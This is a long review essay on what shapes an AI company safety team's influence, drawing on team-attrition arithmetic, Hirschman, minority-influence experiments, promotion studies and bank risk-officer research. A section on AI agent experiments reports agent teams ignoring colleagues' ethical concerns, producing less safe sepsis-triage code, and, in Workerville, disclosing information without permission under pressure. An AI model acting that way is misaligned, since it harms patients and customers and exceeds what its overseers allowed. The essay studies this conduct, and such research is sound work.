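Averages hide who is in the team. Suppose ten members stand at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, with an average of 0.55. If the company promotes the three closest to its own view into other departments, the remaining seven average 0.70. If the three furthest away resign instead, the rest average 0.40. No one has changed their mind in either case. (Raising the rank of the whole team has no such effect, because everyone stays in it.)

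If both things happen, the four people who remain have positions between 0.4 and 0.7, and their average is 0.55, the same as before. A survey that reported only the average would show no change, even though the team had lost six of its ten members and most of its range of opinion.

The team's average also depends on who fills the empty places. If the company replaces the three who resigned with recruits at 1, the average rises to 0.58, slightly higher than before anyone left. If the resignations discourage worried people from applying and the recruits are at 0.5, the average is 0.43. If the company replaces the three who were promoted with recruits at 1, the average is 0.79.

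The promoted members might take their views with them. Suppose that twenty people at 0 shape the company's position, and that the three promoted members, at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, replace three of them. The company's position moves to 0.03, which makes it slightly more careful, but its gap with the remaining team widens from 0.55 to 0.67. The gap would shrink only if the three had more than three-quarters of the weight in the company's position. The team's influence can therefore grow while its distance from the company also grows, and the members left behind may feel more ignored even though the company has moved toward their position.

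Promoting the three most worried members has a much larger effect. The company moves to 0.135, the remaining team averages 0.40, and the gap falls to 0.265. Companies may be reluctant to do this, because executives tend to promote people they find easy to work with. If team members notice that only moderates get promoted, they have a reason to sound moderate. March's slow learners have the same problem, since being slow to adopt the organisation's beliefs helps the organisation more than it helps them.

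Because some seats have more power than others, a single promotion could matter more than all three if it put the person at 0.3 in charge of release decisions. But that person would then work every day with colleagues at 0. If contact closes half the distance each year, the person is at about 0.04 after three years. If it closes only 5% each year, the person is still at about 0.26. Depending on this rate, promoting safety staff could make a company more careful for years, or the staff could quickly come to share their colleagues' views.

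### Exit, voice and loyalty

People who dislike their company's direction also have to decide whether to stay. The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Members of a declining organisation can leave ("exit") or try to change it from within ("voice"). Customers have the same choice when a product gets worse.

Hirschman noticed that exit, when customers leave, can weaken the pressure on an organisation to improve, although economists usually expect it to strengthen that pressure. Nigeria's railways performed badly even though lorries competed with them for freight. The customers who cared most about good service had switched to lorries, so the railways lost the people most likely to complain. The railways could also rely on public money to cover the lost revenue.

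A safety team could stop raising objections in the same way. In the example of ten members, suppose that only the three at 0.8 or above would object to a launch in writing. When they resign, the team's average falls by about a quarter, but the number of written objections falls from three to none.

In Hirschman's account, loyalty discourages people from leaving and so makes them more likely to speak up. But it helps only if it is conditional, because speaking up is more effective when others believe the speaker might leave. Executives would find it harder to ignore a researcher who is difficult to replace and has an offer from a competitor than one who would never resign.

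Hirschman also discussed American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in the government. Their colleagues gave them the role of official dissenter, which eased the dissenters' consciences and made their objections predictable and easy to discount. They had a reason to stay, because an official who resigns still lives in a country at war, unlike a customer who can escape a bad product by no longer buying it. A researcher who leaves an AI company is in a similar position, because its models will affect people outside it too. Such people can always tell themselves that things would be even worse without them, and the argument seems stronger the worse things get. Hirschman saw the danger in this, but he also thought it could be valuable to have some doubters still inside when a crisis came. He pointed out that people who leave can keep objecting, so the choice may be whether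 to argue from inside or outside.

### Ten people at a careless company

AI safety researchers disagree about how much a few concerned employees can achieve by staying. One version of the dispute concerns a hypothetical company that is in a hurry and doesn't take the danger of misaligned models very seriously, although about ten of its thousand or so researchers do.

The optimists argue that these ten could still reduce the danger substantially. Many AI companies are loosely run, and people who want to do something can often just do it. The ten would have little political capital, so they would have to choose measures that required little from the company and didn't get in colleagues' way. Letting them carry on would then be less trouble than firing them.

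Critics reply that almost any useful work disrupts other people's. Even finding out how a system operates means interrupting a busy engineer. They also expect the company to give the group less computing power than the optimists predict. Ten people out of a thousand might seem entitled to 1% of it. The optimists suggested that the group could get 3%, because many of its requests would be obviously reasonable. One critic guessed 0.3%, because the company would consider the group's work less useful than other research. The critic accepted that ten well-chosen people might do better than ten typical safety researchers, and the optimists agreed that some of the ten would need unusual political skill.

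The group's members should not necessarily leave, even though critics are probably right that they would meet resistance on most things. A few successful measures might be worth more than what they could do elsewhere. Staying matters more at companies with few safety staff, where a worried employee also has the fewest allies, because one resignation removes a tenth of a group of ten but only a hundredth of a group of a hundred.

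Both sides mostly discuss safeguards that a small group can put in place itself. Stopping a launch, by contrast, necessarily disrupts many other people's work. Ten people who had quietly made a company's models safer might still have no influence on when it released them.

### Unmeasured quantities

No AI company seems to have published the numbers needed to make predictions from these models. Outsiders can count some resignations, but they rarely know how many people moved to another team, who replaced them or what the replacements believed. They also can't tell how much influence a promoted member has on release decisions.

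The effect of contact may be the easiest of these to estimate. Srivastava, Goldberg, Manian and colleagues (2016), in *Enculturation Trajectories and Individual Attainment*, used the language of 10.24 million internal emails at a mid-sized technology firm to trace how employees adapted to its culture. An AI company could analyze its safety team's messages in a similar way. But this would measure whether testers came to write like product managers, and a tester can pick up the company's jargon while remaining just as worried about its models.

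Surveys would measure people's beliefs more directly. Each year, a company could ask recruits, safety staff and executives the same questions, such as how many weeks of testing a new model needs, and repeat the questions after someone is promoted or resigns. It would need separate questions for different dangers, because someone can agree with the company about biological weapons and disagree about models escaping control. Even then, the people who disagree most with the company might not want to tell their employer.

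## Experiments on dissenting minorities, critics, promotion and safety roles

In a laboratory, psychologists can change one thing about a group of dissenters and see whether other people listen to them more. An AI company is unlikely to allow this kind of experiment on its own staff. The participants have mostly been students judging colours, countries or university rules, so the results need some care when applied to a launch. Since 2026, researchers have also run experiments on teams of AI agents, which lack the students' loyalties but work on tasks closer to a release.

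### Two people who say blue is green

In 1969 Serge Moscovici and two colleagues asked groups of six people to name the colours of slides. All the slides were blue, but two people in each group were actors who called them green. According to the study-notes site tutor2u, the sample was 172 women and there were 36 slides.

When the actors said "green" every time, the real participants said it on 8.42% of trials, or about three slides in 36, according to Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues (2016), in *Minority Influence*. In a control group without actors, the figure was 0.25%. When the actors said "green" only two-thirds of the time, the figure was 1.25%, not significantly different from the control group's. The consistent actors had a small effect on average, but 32% of participants said "green" at least once, according to Macmillan's textbook chapter *Minority Influence*.

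Participants then judged colours alone, in a series that ranged gradually from blue to green. Those who had heard the consistent actors started to say "green" earlier than the control group, so the actors had apparently changed where participants drew the line between the two colours.

Majorities won far more open agreement than minorities. In 1976 Moscovici and Lage repeated the experiment with the original numbers, and also with four actors and two real participants. Participants said "green" 40.16% of the time when faced with a consistent majority, and 10.07% with a consistent minority. But only the consistent minority changed people's answers on the later colour test.

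Seeing a principle behind a minority's answers affected listeners more than hearing the same answer repeated. In a 1974 study by Nemeth and colleagues, some actors always said "green", while others said "green" for bright slides and "green-blue" for dim ones, or the reverse. Participants thought the actors whose answers varied with brightness were more confident, and they said "green" more often after hearing them. A safety team can show a similar pattern by objecting when a model fails a particular test and approving the launch when it passes.

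Tone can also matter. Gabriel Mugny gave people political texts from minority groups, such as ecologists and opponents of the military. In some versions the group was "absolutely" in favour of an extreme position on every theme, and in others it was "rather" in favour on some themes. Readers considered both groups equally consistent, but generally agreed more openly with the flexible one. A few studies found that a dogmatic minority pushed people away from its position.

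Mugny's explanation was that a minority faces two audiences. It has to be firm with those in power, so that everyone else sees it as a real alternative, but it should negotiate with the wider population. At an AI company, that population would be the engineers and product managers, and a safety team might win them over by being flexible about how they run a test. This helps less if the chief executive decides alone.

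### Private agreement and launch dates

Moscovici concluded from such results that majorities and minorities influence people differently. People go along with a majority in public without rethinking the question. They resist a minority in public because they don't want to look deviant. But the minority's persistence makes them examine the question, and they may change their minds privately or later, which he called "conversion".

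Wood and four colleagues tested the idea in 1994 by combining the results of 97 experiments. They distinguished between agreeing with the minority in its presence, agreeing on a private questionnaire, and changing an opinion on a related question without noticing the connection. In the third case, for example, someone who hears a minority argue that corporations are mainly responsible for pollution might later blame individuals less.

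Wood, Pool and colleagues (1996) summarise the results in *Self-Definition, Defensive Processing, and Influence*. Minorities produced small to moderate agreement on direct questions and significantly more on indirect ones. Majorities produced more agreement than minorities on direct questions, both in public and in private, but there was no difference between them on indirect questions. Moscovici was therefore right that minorities have more influence than people openly admit, but majorities also changed people's private opinions, which he had not expected.

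The 1994 results also complicate the idea that people secretly agree with a minority and only hide it from others. On direct questions, participants agreed with the minority no more in private than in public. They seemed unwilling to side with it even in their own minds. This reluctance appeared mainly when the minority was an unusual social group, such as an international feminist organisation. When the researchers described the minority only by its size, such as the 18% of the population who hold an opinion, participants agreed as much on direct questions as on indirect ones.

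That difference matters for a team with a strong identity, because an executive may find it easier to agree with "a fifth of our researchers" than with "the safety people", even if both phrases describe the same researchers making the same argument.

Wood and colleagues then ran two experiments on how people's own identities affect this. In the first, they told students at Texas A&M University that a survey had found that most American students there disagreed with them, either about friends who take illegal drugs or about considering a person's sex in promotions. They analysed 90 of the 198 participants, mainly because they wanted only students for whom being a Texas A&M student was either very important or unimportant. Only those who thought it important moved towards the majority, partly by reinterpreting the statement they were judging. "I would not approve of a friend who took illegal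 drugs" can mean ending the friendship or merely disliking the habit, so a student can agree with the majority by choosing the meaning that suits them.

The second experiment is more worrying for a safety team. Students moved away from their own opinion after learning that a minority they disliked, and did not want to resemble, shared it. If product managers feel this way about the safety team, some who privately wanted a delay may start to doubt the need for one once the team asks for it.

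To influence a release decision, a safety team needs the person in charge to agree with it openly, before the launch date, on the exact question it has raised. Minorities are weakest at winning this kind of agreement. They may change someone's mind privately, but that change can come too late, even when it lasts. In a 2003 study by Tafani and colleagues of what people count as a drug, a minority's indirect influence was still measurable ten days later, while a majority's was not. A change of mind a week after a launch can't affect that launch, but it could still affect the next one, or the company's general rule on how long testing should take.

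Indirect change could also help with other risks. Suppose an executive rejects a warning about biological weapons but later approves more money for testing cyberattacks. The team would have had some influence, but even the executive would find it hard to trace.

A minority can also improve a decision without persuading anyone that it is right. Nemeth and Wachtler (1983) asked people to find a shape hidden in more complicated figures. Participants who heard answers from a minority found more correct figures that nobody had mentioned than participants who heard answers from a majority, even when the minority was wrong about the difficult figure. So a mistaken warning might still lead engineers to look again at a model and find a different fault. But this may not happen if people have a ready reason to think the dissenters simply made a mistake. When Mugny gave participants such a reason, by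 telling them that the task involved optical illusions, a minority had no direct or indirect influence.

The most dramatic evidence for conversion has not held up well. Moscovici and Personnaz (1980) had people look at a blue slide and then report the colour of the afterimage on a white screen. People who had heard a minority call the slide green reported afterimages closer to the one that green would produce, as if their perception had changed. Later researchers found similar shifts with majorities, or found shifts only in participants who were suspicious of the experiment. *Majority and minority influence using the afterimage paradigm* reports a replication with a less ambiguous slide, which again found shifts for both majorities and minorities. The results fitted a simpler explanation, that people look harder at the slide after hearing a strange answer. This weakens the case for a special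 kind of minority influence, although a safety team would still achieve a lot by getting executives to look harder at a model's test results.

These studies are also hard to apply to AI companies for two reasons. First, researchers usually define a minority as having no special competence or status, to separate its influence from that of experts. Safety researchers are experts, so people may openly agree with them more often than with students who call blue slides green. Second, many of the studies measure individuals' opinions, whereas people often discuss a launch in a meeting. *Minority Influence: An Agenda for Study of Social Change* points to separate work on groups that argue and decide together, such as juries, where a faction's chance of winning depends partly on the kind of decision. A disagreement about whether a model passed a test may therefore go differently from one about how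 much risk is acceptable.

### Who may criticise

Listeners care who is objecting as well as how many people object. In *It's OK if we say it, but you can't* (Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson, 2002), Australians read comments about Australia from a speaker described as either Australian or foreign. They tolerated criticism from the Australian surprisingly well but became defensive when it came from the foreigner. University students responded the same way to comments about students. Psychologists call this difference the intergroup sensitivity effect. A further experiment traced it to people seeing an insider's criticism as more legitimate and more constructive.

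This effect is the best experimental support for the argument that a distinct identity weakens a safety team, because that argument assumes executives discount outsiders. But the effect depends on whom the listener considers an insider, which can change with the situation.

In three experiments, Hornsey and Imani's *Criticizing Groups from the Inside and the Outside* (2004) tested whether people accept an outsider's criticism more readily if the outsider has experience of their group. Foreigners who criticised Australia met just as much defensiveness if they had a lot of experience of the country as those with little. The University of Queensland's *It's ok if we say it, no one else can* (2004) gives the example of critics who had lived and worked there for several years. People's reactions depended on whether they thought the critic meant to be constructive.

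However, insiders could lose their advantage if they had too little experience of the group. A safety researcher who joined last month may have this problem even if colleagues accept them as an insider. If engineers still see a researcher as an outsider, learning every detail of the product may not be enough, and suggesting a fix along with the objection could be more useful.

The audience also affects how people receive criticism from insiders. In *Keeping it in-house* (Hornsey, de Bruijn and colleagues, 2005), people thought it less appropriate for insiders to criticise their group to outsiders than to fellow members. Other experiments suggest that insiders have an advantage as critics in private but lose it in front of a large public audience. A safety researcher who signs an open letter may therefore lose some goodwill inside the company while adding to the pressure from outside. Whether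 that is worthwhile depends on how much influence the researcher had to begin with.

*Responses to Within-Group Criticism* reports that a critic's record of following the group's norms affected reactions to the criticism only among people who identified strongly with the group. A tester's record at the company may therefore matter most to its most loyal employees.

Psychologists first thought people preferred internal critics because they were defending their own group, but later experiments cast some doubt on this explanation. *Rules of engagement* reports three experiments on public debate about refugees, in which people preferred internal critics even when the criticism was aimed at another group. They also penalised members of their own group for criticising outsiders. Thürmer and McCrea (2021), in *Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect*, ran a larger experiment and registered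 their predictions beforehand, because they considered many of the classic studies too small. They expected that only people whose own group was criticised would accept a personal loss to act on their annoyance. Instead, uninvolved bystanders preferred internal critics even more strongly than those people did, in both words and actions.

The results favour the explanation that people follow a general social norm that criticism of a group should come from its own members. If so, a safety team could have trouble even with people who have no loyalty to the product team. An executive from finance might think it rude of the testers to criticise another department's model. But a company can change a norm more easily than it can change whom people feel attached to. It could, for example, state in every product plan that the safety team will criticise the product. The critics in these experiments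 had volunteered their opinions, whereas a tester is paid to find faults. Colleagues may resent paid criticism less, or take it less seriously because they expect it.

### Emphasising the whole company

One obvious response is to turn outsiders into insiders by stressing what everyone shares. Hornsey and Hogg found that this can instead increase bias if the smaller groups get no recognition. A later experiment by Crisp, Stone and Hall (2006) in a similar setting helps explain why, because the high bias came from students who identified strongly with their own faculty. Emphasising the whole company might therefore annoy the safety team members who care most about their team.

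Stone and Crisp (2007), in *Superordinate and Subgroup Identification as Predictors of Intergroup Evaluation*, also looked at attachment to the larger group. They ran five studies with a total of 346 British participants, mostly aged about 20. Participants rated how strongly they identified as British and as European. In most of the studies, the researchers then reminded them of their European identity, either with a passage arguing that British people should call themselves simply European or just by asking which continent they came from. Finally, participants rated British and French people, and the researchers used the difference between the two ratings to measure bias.

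In the first study, of 85 students, a student who scored one standard deviation higher on British identity had a bias score about 0.43 standard deviations higher. The same increase in European identity went with a bias score 0.39 standard deviations lower. The two effects added together, so a student one standard deviation above average on both would have a bias score only 0.04 standard deviations above average.

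The other four studies found the same pattern, with effects between 0.40 and 0.49 for British identity and between 0.24 and 0.39 in the other direction for European identity. A feeling of similarity seems to explain the pattern. People who identified strongly with Europe felt more similar to the French and rated them more highly, but did not rate the British any lower.

This supports dual identification, because members could stay strongly attached to their team if they were also attached to the company. But people may need to be reminded of the larger identity before it helps. In the fourth study, European identity significantly predicted bias only after participants had read the passage about Europe, while British identity predicted it both before and after. The fifth study, which compared separate groups of people, showed a similar pattern, but the relationship between European identity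 and bias did not differ significantly between the groups.

Reminding everyone of the company's mission before a launch meeting would probably help only with employees who already care about the mission. Stone and Crisp measured people's attachment to Europe and did not try to create it, so their results don't show how a company could make its safety staff feel loyal. Their studies also measured bias rather than influence.

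### Promoting a few

A company can also make insiders of particular people by promoting them. Wright, Taylor and Moghaddam (1990), in *Responding to Membership in a Disadvantaged Group*, studied the effect on those who stay behind. Participants started in a low-status group and took a test to enter a high-status one with better rewards. The researchers told everyone that they had not got in, but varied how open the high-status group was. Some participants believed it accepted anyone who did well enough. Others learned that it had a quota of 30% or 2% for people from their group, or that it was closed to them completely.

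Participants could then accept the result, ask individually for another chance, protest individually, or try to get the others in their group to act together, within the rules or against them. Those who believed the high-status group was open mostly accepted their position or asked for another chance. Only those who believed it was completely closed favoured collective protest that broke the rules. Even with a 2% quota, which made entry almost impossible, people preferred to protest on their own.

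If safety researchers behaved like this, promoting one of them to a release committee could make the others less likely to object together, because each might start thinking about their own chances of joining it. This could happen even if the company did not intend it and the person it promoted was an excellent choice.

The comparison has limits. Safety researchers at the leading companies are well paid and can usually find another job, so they are hardly a disadvantaged group in the ordinary sense. Their disadvantage, if they have one, is a lack of say over releases. The participants also wanted to join the high-status group for their own benefit, whereas a safety team wants the company to behave differently. If a promoted colleague delays a dangerous launch, everyone on the team gets what they wanted, so the others may have less reason to protest.

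Promoted people may also distance themselves from their old group. Most of the evidence concerns women in male-dominated professions. In a 2004 study by Naomi Ellemers and colleagues, male and female doctoral students described themselves as equally committed to their work, but university staff thought the women were less committed, and female staff believed this most strongly. One explanation is that women who had succeeded in a hostile environment did so partly by setting themselves apart from other women. (It is also possible that they had needed exceptional commitment in their own time and judged the students by that standard.)

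An experiment with senior Dutch policewomen shows that not everyone responds this way. In 2011 Belle Derks and colleagues asked some of them to recall a time when being a woman had disadvantaged them at work, and others a time when it had not mattered. Remembering the bias led women who identified weakly with other women to describe themselves as more masculine and to distance themselves from female colleagues. Women who identified strongly with other women became more motivated to help them advance.

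A promoted tester probably feels less pressure than the policewomen did to distance themselves from their old group, because testers don't face sexism for being testers. But someone who has just joined a group of executives may well want to show that they aren't one of the people who object to everything. If the finding about policewomen applies here, testers who identify strongly with their team would be less likely to distance themselves in this way.

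### A safety lead among AI agents

Experiments with human participants rarely test how an organisation should divide responsibility, because that requires many teams doing the same job under different arrangements. Such experiments are easier to run with AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools such as a code editor. Researchers can put several agents in a team, give each a role, and run the same project dozens of times.

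*AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study published by Anthropic, compared single agents with teams on ten consulting jobs and two software projects, each with a business goal that conflicted with an ethical one. Teams consistently did better on the business goal and worse on the ethical one. When a bank asked how to make more money from loans, a single agent scored 0.1 on business and 1.0 on ethics, out of a maximum of 1. The team, which proposed looking for customers in poor areas and refinancing their loans automatically, scored 0.8 on business and 0.35 on ethics.

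In the consulting teams, some agents raised ethical concerns by email. Other agents ignored them or left them out of later conversations, though none had careers or group loyalties to defend. So product staff who stop inviting a safety researcher to meetings may just be concentrating on their own part of the work, and have nothing against the safety team.

The result depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 showed a much smaller gap on the consulting tasks than Opus 4.1. The team's structure, such as whether it had a hierarchy, made little difference.

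*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, used five Claude models to study what would close the gap. In the main task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, but a missed case of sepsis was fatal. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs to no more than $1,000 per patient.

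The agents knew both goals but could not meet both, so they had to choose. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching 27 of them would cost at least $1,445 per patient, while a program that stayed within budget could treat only 14 people, half the number who had sepsis. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases the program caught.

Each team had a manager and eight coders who could not message each other. The manager split the project into eight parts and gave one to each coder. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's safety score was about 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

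The researchers tried many remedies. Having agents review one another's code did not reliably help, whether the reviewers were specialists, fellow coders or the manager, and even when they had instructions to look for safety problems. It also did not help to tell every coder that they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety, or to require them to report concerns to the manager. A group chat helped somewhat with the two most capable models.

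Safety improved most when the manager both wrote a document setting out what the whole system had to do to be safe and made one of the coders the safety lead. The lead was responsible for the finished program and could change any file, including other coders' work. The table shows how much each arrangement raised the safety score above an ordinary team's, averaged across the five models. It also covers a second task, in which agents built a news recommender that had to attract readers without spreading misinformation.

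| Arrangement | Sepsis program (percentage points) | News recommender (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 4.3 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (not significant) |
| Document and lead | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent, no team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

For Mythos Preview on the sepsis task, the combination raised the score by 84 points, enough for the team to catch more cases than a single agent. On the recommender task, the lead alone made almost no difference, and even with the combination, teams did somewhat worse than single agents. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, about 3 points, but the largest on the sepsis task, so a company could not have predicted one gap from the other.

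Srinivasan and colleagues argue that the sepsis teams suffered from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to somebody else. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Ordinary teams did all three less often than single agents. Differences in this behaviour statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between the two and 76% of the benefit of a safety lead, but only 6% of the benefit of the document, which seems to have worked by making each coder more cautious. On the recommender, the same behaviour accounted for only 16% of the gap. This evidence is correlational, because the researchers assigned the arrangements at random but only observed the testing and fixing.

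This is evidence against distributed responsibility, at least when a company tells everyone that safety is their job and makes no one answerable for the whole product. If a company spreads safety work across its product teams, as OpenAI reportedly did with its preparedness work in 2026, each team might test its own part and leave the finished model untested. Unlike most human safety teams, though, the safety lead on the sepsis task could repair the product itself and had no chief executive to overrule it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is closer to the reviewers in the experiment, who could send work back but not fix it, and its recommendations bind leadership even less than the reviewers' recommendations bound the coders.

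A higher safety score also did not necessarily mean a better decision. A program that treated everybody would catch every case of sepsis but cost $4,000 per patient. The researchers used the single agent's choice as their standard because, they reasoned, it shows what an informed and well-intentioned decision-maker would do. In a real company, executives and safety staff would probably first disagree about what the standard should be.

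In the consulting tasks, the researchers placed an "ethics lead" outside the normal chain of command and gave it explicit authority over the team. With Opus 4.1, teams with an ethics lead scored higher on ethics than a single agent. The ethics lead is the closest role in these experiments to an independent safety officer. However, its independence came from a few lines of instructions, and it did not risk a job, friendships or stock options by using its authority.

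*Workerville* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents under pressure similar to what human staff face from managers and colleagues. The researchers gave six models 210 workplace tasks under 16 sets of conditions. A supervisor could urge the agent to act before getting approval or tell it to follow the process. Other agents could recommend shortcuts or warn against them, and the agent's memory of past work could make it more resentful or more careful.

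Agents disclosed information without permission in 16.5% of cases when none of these influences pushed the wrong way, 60.1% when two did, and 50.3% when all three did, so the pressures did not simply add up. The agents' behaviour changed a great deal although the model and the task stayed the same. If safety staff are even partly like this, a company that hires careful people and then has their managers hurry them could lose much of the benefit. *Workerville* did not include a safety lead like the one on the sepsis task, and the sepsis lead's colleagues were cooperative and had nothing to gain from its failure.

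## Field studies of specialist teams in health care, banking and spaceflight

Specialists with salaries, budgets and bosses may not behave like students judging coloured slides. Researchers have studied them in health services, banks and NASA, where the outcomes include bad loans and a lost spacecraft. But nobody assigned these specialists to their organisations at random, so when an organisation with a strong risk team avoids disaster, the team may have changed its decisions, or the organisation may have been careful anyway.

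### Attachment to the team and to the organisation

In *Intergroup behaviour in organizations* (1999), Hennessy and West tested social identity theory on 112 staff in 17 work groups of a community health-care organisation. They asked staff how strongly they identified with their group and with the organisation, and whether they thought the groups competed for scarce resources. Staff who identified mainly with their work group favoured that group more, as Tajfel's experiments would suggest.

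Staff discriminated between groups when they divided resources, but how strongly they identified with their own group did not predict this. So if a safety team asks for a tenth of a company's computing power, an executive shouldn't assume the request comes from team loyalty. A product team with hardly any group identity might ask for just as much.

Attachment to a team and attachment to an organisation also seem to affect different things. *Foci of attachment in organizations* (Riketta and Van Dick, 2005) combined the results of earlier studies that measured one or both. According to Asencio's (2015) summary of this research, attachment to the team shapes how people feel and behave towards the team, while attachment to the organisation affects their satisfaction with it and whether they intend to leave. A close-knit safety team could therefore still lose testers who enjoy working together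 but resign because of what the company does.

People may also form the two attachments differently. According to *A review on asymmetries in workgroup and organizational identifications*, they identify with a work group by seeing their own traits in it, and with an organisation by seeing its traits in themselves. A recruit who is worried about AI can therefore identify with a team of worried people without changing, but might have to take on some of the company's outlook to identify with the company.

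*Working With Subgroup Identities to Build Organizational Identification* (Peters, Haslam and colleagues, 2012) reports on a two-day workshop meant to strengthen participants' attachment to both their subgroup and the wider organisation. The director of a British military health organisation with about 1,800 staff had asked the researchers to run it for its senior officers. Twenty took part, and the researchers analysed data from the 16 who stayed throughout.

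On the first day, the officers named the colleagues they felt closest to and agreed on four groups that represented the organisation. Each group met separately to list its goals and the obstacles to them. On the second day, the groups compared their lists, looked for shared goals and wrote a joint strategy.

After each day, the officers rated how far their views had changed, from −3 (much less than before) to +3 (much more). After the first day, they reported a rise of 0.54 in identification with their own group and no significant rise in identification with the organisation. After the second, they reported rises of 0.81 for their group and 0.78 for the organisation. Their support for the organisation's strategy didn't change on the first day but rose by 0.94 on the second. Officers who came to identify more with their own group also tended to identify more with the organisation.

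This is encouraging but weak evidence for dual identification. The study had no comparison group, and Peters and colleagues acknowledge that any enjoyable activity might have had the same effect. The officers judged their own changes at the workshop itself, and nobody checked whether the changes lasted. They had also just written the strategy they said they supported. If an AI company held a similar workshop with its safety team and then launched its models exactly as before, it might gain the team's support without giving the team any influence.

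### Chief risk officers and bank losses

A bank's risk managers resemble an AI company's safety team. The bank pays them to limit the risks its own traders and lenders take, and executives can overrule them or leave them out of decisions. Unlike most AI companies, listed banks must publish a good deal about who their senior officers are, and their losses show up in their accounts and share prices.

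Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, collected this information for 72 American banking groups, which held 78% of the country's bank assets at the end of 2007. They built an index of the strength and independence of each bank's risk management from six measures. Four concern the chief risk officer, who is in charge of risk across the whole bank:

- whether the bank had one
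- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether they were among the five best-paid executives
- how their pay compared with the chief executive's

The other two measures are whether the board committee that oversees risk had an independent director with experience in finance, and whether it met more often than the average committee. Ellul and Yerramilli used a statistical method called principal component analysis to weight the measures, so they did not have to choose the weights themselves.

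The main outcome was "tail risk", the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. The average bank's tail risk was 4.7%. Banks whose index was one standard deviation higher in 2005 and 2006 had 10.64% lower tail risk during the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. They also had fewer bad loans and higher profits.

Ellul and Yerramilli compared banks with one another over the longer period from 1995 to 2010 and found that those with an index one standard deviation higher had 5.4% lower tail risk the following year. When they compared each bank with itself in other years, the difference was 13.2%. For the average bank, a 13.2% reduction would mean losing about 4.1% on a very bad day instead of 4.7%, which is a modest improvement.

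Comparing a bank with itself rules out explanations based on permanent differences, such as a culture that has always been cautious, but not the possibility that a bank became more cautious and promoted its risk officer at the same time. To address this, Ellul and Yerramilli predicted each bank's index from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000. The results were similar. But this method assumes that the other banks' reforms were connected with a bank's later losses only through its own risk management. The assumption would fail if, for example, supervisors had pressed all banks of that size to be more careful in several ways at once. Ellul and Yerramilli themselves think that both explanations matter and are very difficult to separate.

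It is also unclear which part of the index matters most. In the crisis years, lower tail risk and fewer bad loans were linked mainly to better oversight by the board committee, while higher profits were linked mainly to a better-paid risk officer. Over the longer period, only the officer's relative pay was linked to tail risk in comparisons between banks. When Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, neither the officer's pay nor the committee's oversight was linked to tail risk. These results don't show whether an AI company that wanted to copy the careful banks should promote its head of safety or put someone who understands AI on its board's safety committee.

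Two other results are discouraging for safety teams. Banks with a high index had better share returns only during the crisis, so in ordinary years an executive who looked at the share price would have seen no reason to pay for strong risk management. And the banks with the highest tail risk during the Russian financial crisis of 1998 did not strengthen their risk management more than other banks afterwards, so a bad experience does not necessarily give a company's risk specialists more power.

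### Appointments that the law required

If high rank makes risk managers effective, a law that forces banks to appoint senior risk managers might reduce risk. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 allows a test of this. It required listed American banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to also have a chief risk officer who reported directly to both the chief executive and the committee.

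*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) studied 94 banks from 2005 to 2015, before and after a law required banks to have risk committees and risk officers. It compared banks that had to create them with banks that already had them. Risk fell after the law passed, but the study found no detectable effect from the new committees and weak evidence that the new risk officers increased risk.

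Balasubramanyan and colleagues also compared banks just above and just below the size thresholds, and again found no effect. However, that comparison provides very little evidence about risk officers. In a later summary of the research, Balasubramanyan and colleagues (2023) wrote that too few banks were near the $50 billion threshold for such a comparison. Stulz and Tompkins, who also interviewed people about the work of risk committees, likewise found that setting up a risk committee does not reduce a bank's risk on average.

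These findings conflict with Ellul and Yerramilli's less than they seem to. Balasubramanyan and colleagues counted a bank as having a risk officer if an executive's title contained the word "risk". They could not tell from public documents whether the officer really reported to the chief executive and the committee. A bank could satisfy the law with an officer whom nobody listened to, and Ellul and Yerramilli's index would give that bank a low score if the officer was junior and badly paid. Banks did write about risk more, with the average annual report using the word 170 times in 2005 and 322 times in 2015.

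Who a bank's risk officer reports to may matter more than whether the bank has one. Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, who found that banks whose risk officer reported to the board had higher share returns in 2007 and 2008.

A more worrying possibility is that banks promoted the wrong kind of risk manager. Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Dobbin (2017), in *The Hazards of Expert Control*, studied why banks bought so many new and complex derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a loan or a share price. According to the University of Toronto, which summarised the research, they examined the 157 largest American banks between 1995 and 2010. Banks with a chief risk officer were substantially more likely to use the riskiest kinds of derivative, but no more likely to use older and safer kinds. JP Morgan's credit derivatives grew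 more than twentyfold between 2002, the year it promoted a chief risk officer, and 2008. (One bank's growth in a booming market proves little without the comparison with other banks.)

Pernell and her colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that the risk managers had changed. Banks had relied on them to get through the crises of the 1980s, but they lost power in the 1990s, when the economy was booming and few people feared a catastrophe. They responded by presenting themselves as experts who could help the bank earn more for the risks it took. When new laws in the early 2000s encouraged banks to show that they took risk seriously, banks made these risk managers executives.

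In this case, the risk managers moved closer to the bank and gained rank, and may have made it less careful. Someone who measured only their closeness to the bank, or only their seniority, would have thought things were going well. A safety team could follow a similar path if it won a place at executive meetings by offering to help the company ship faster.

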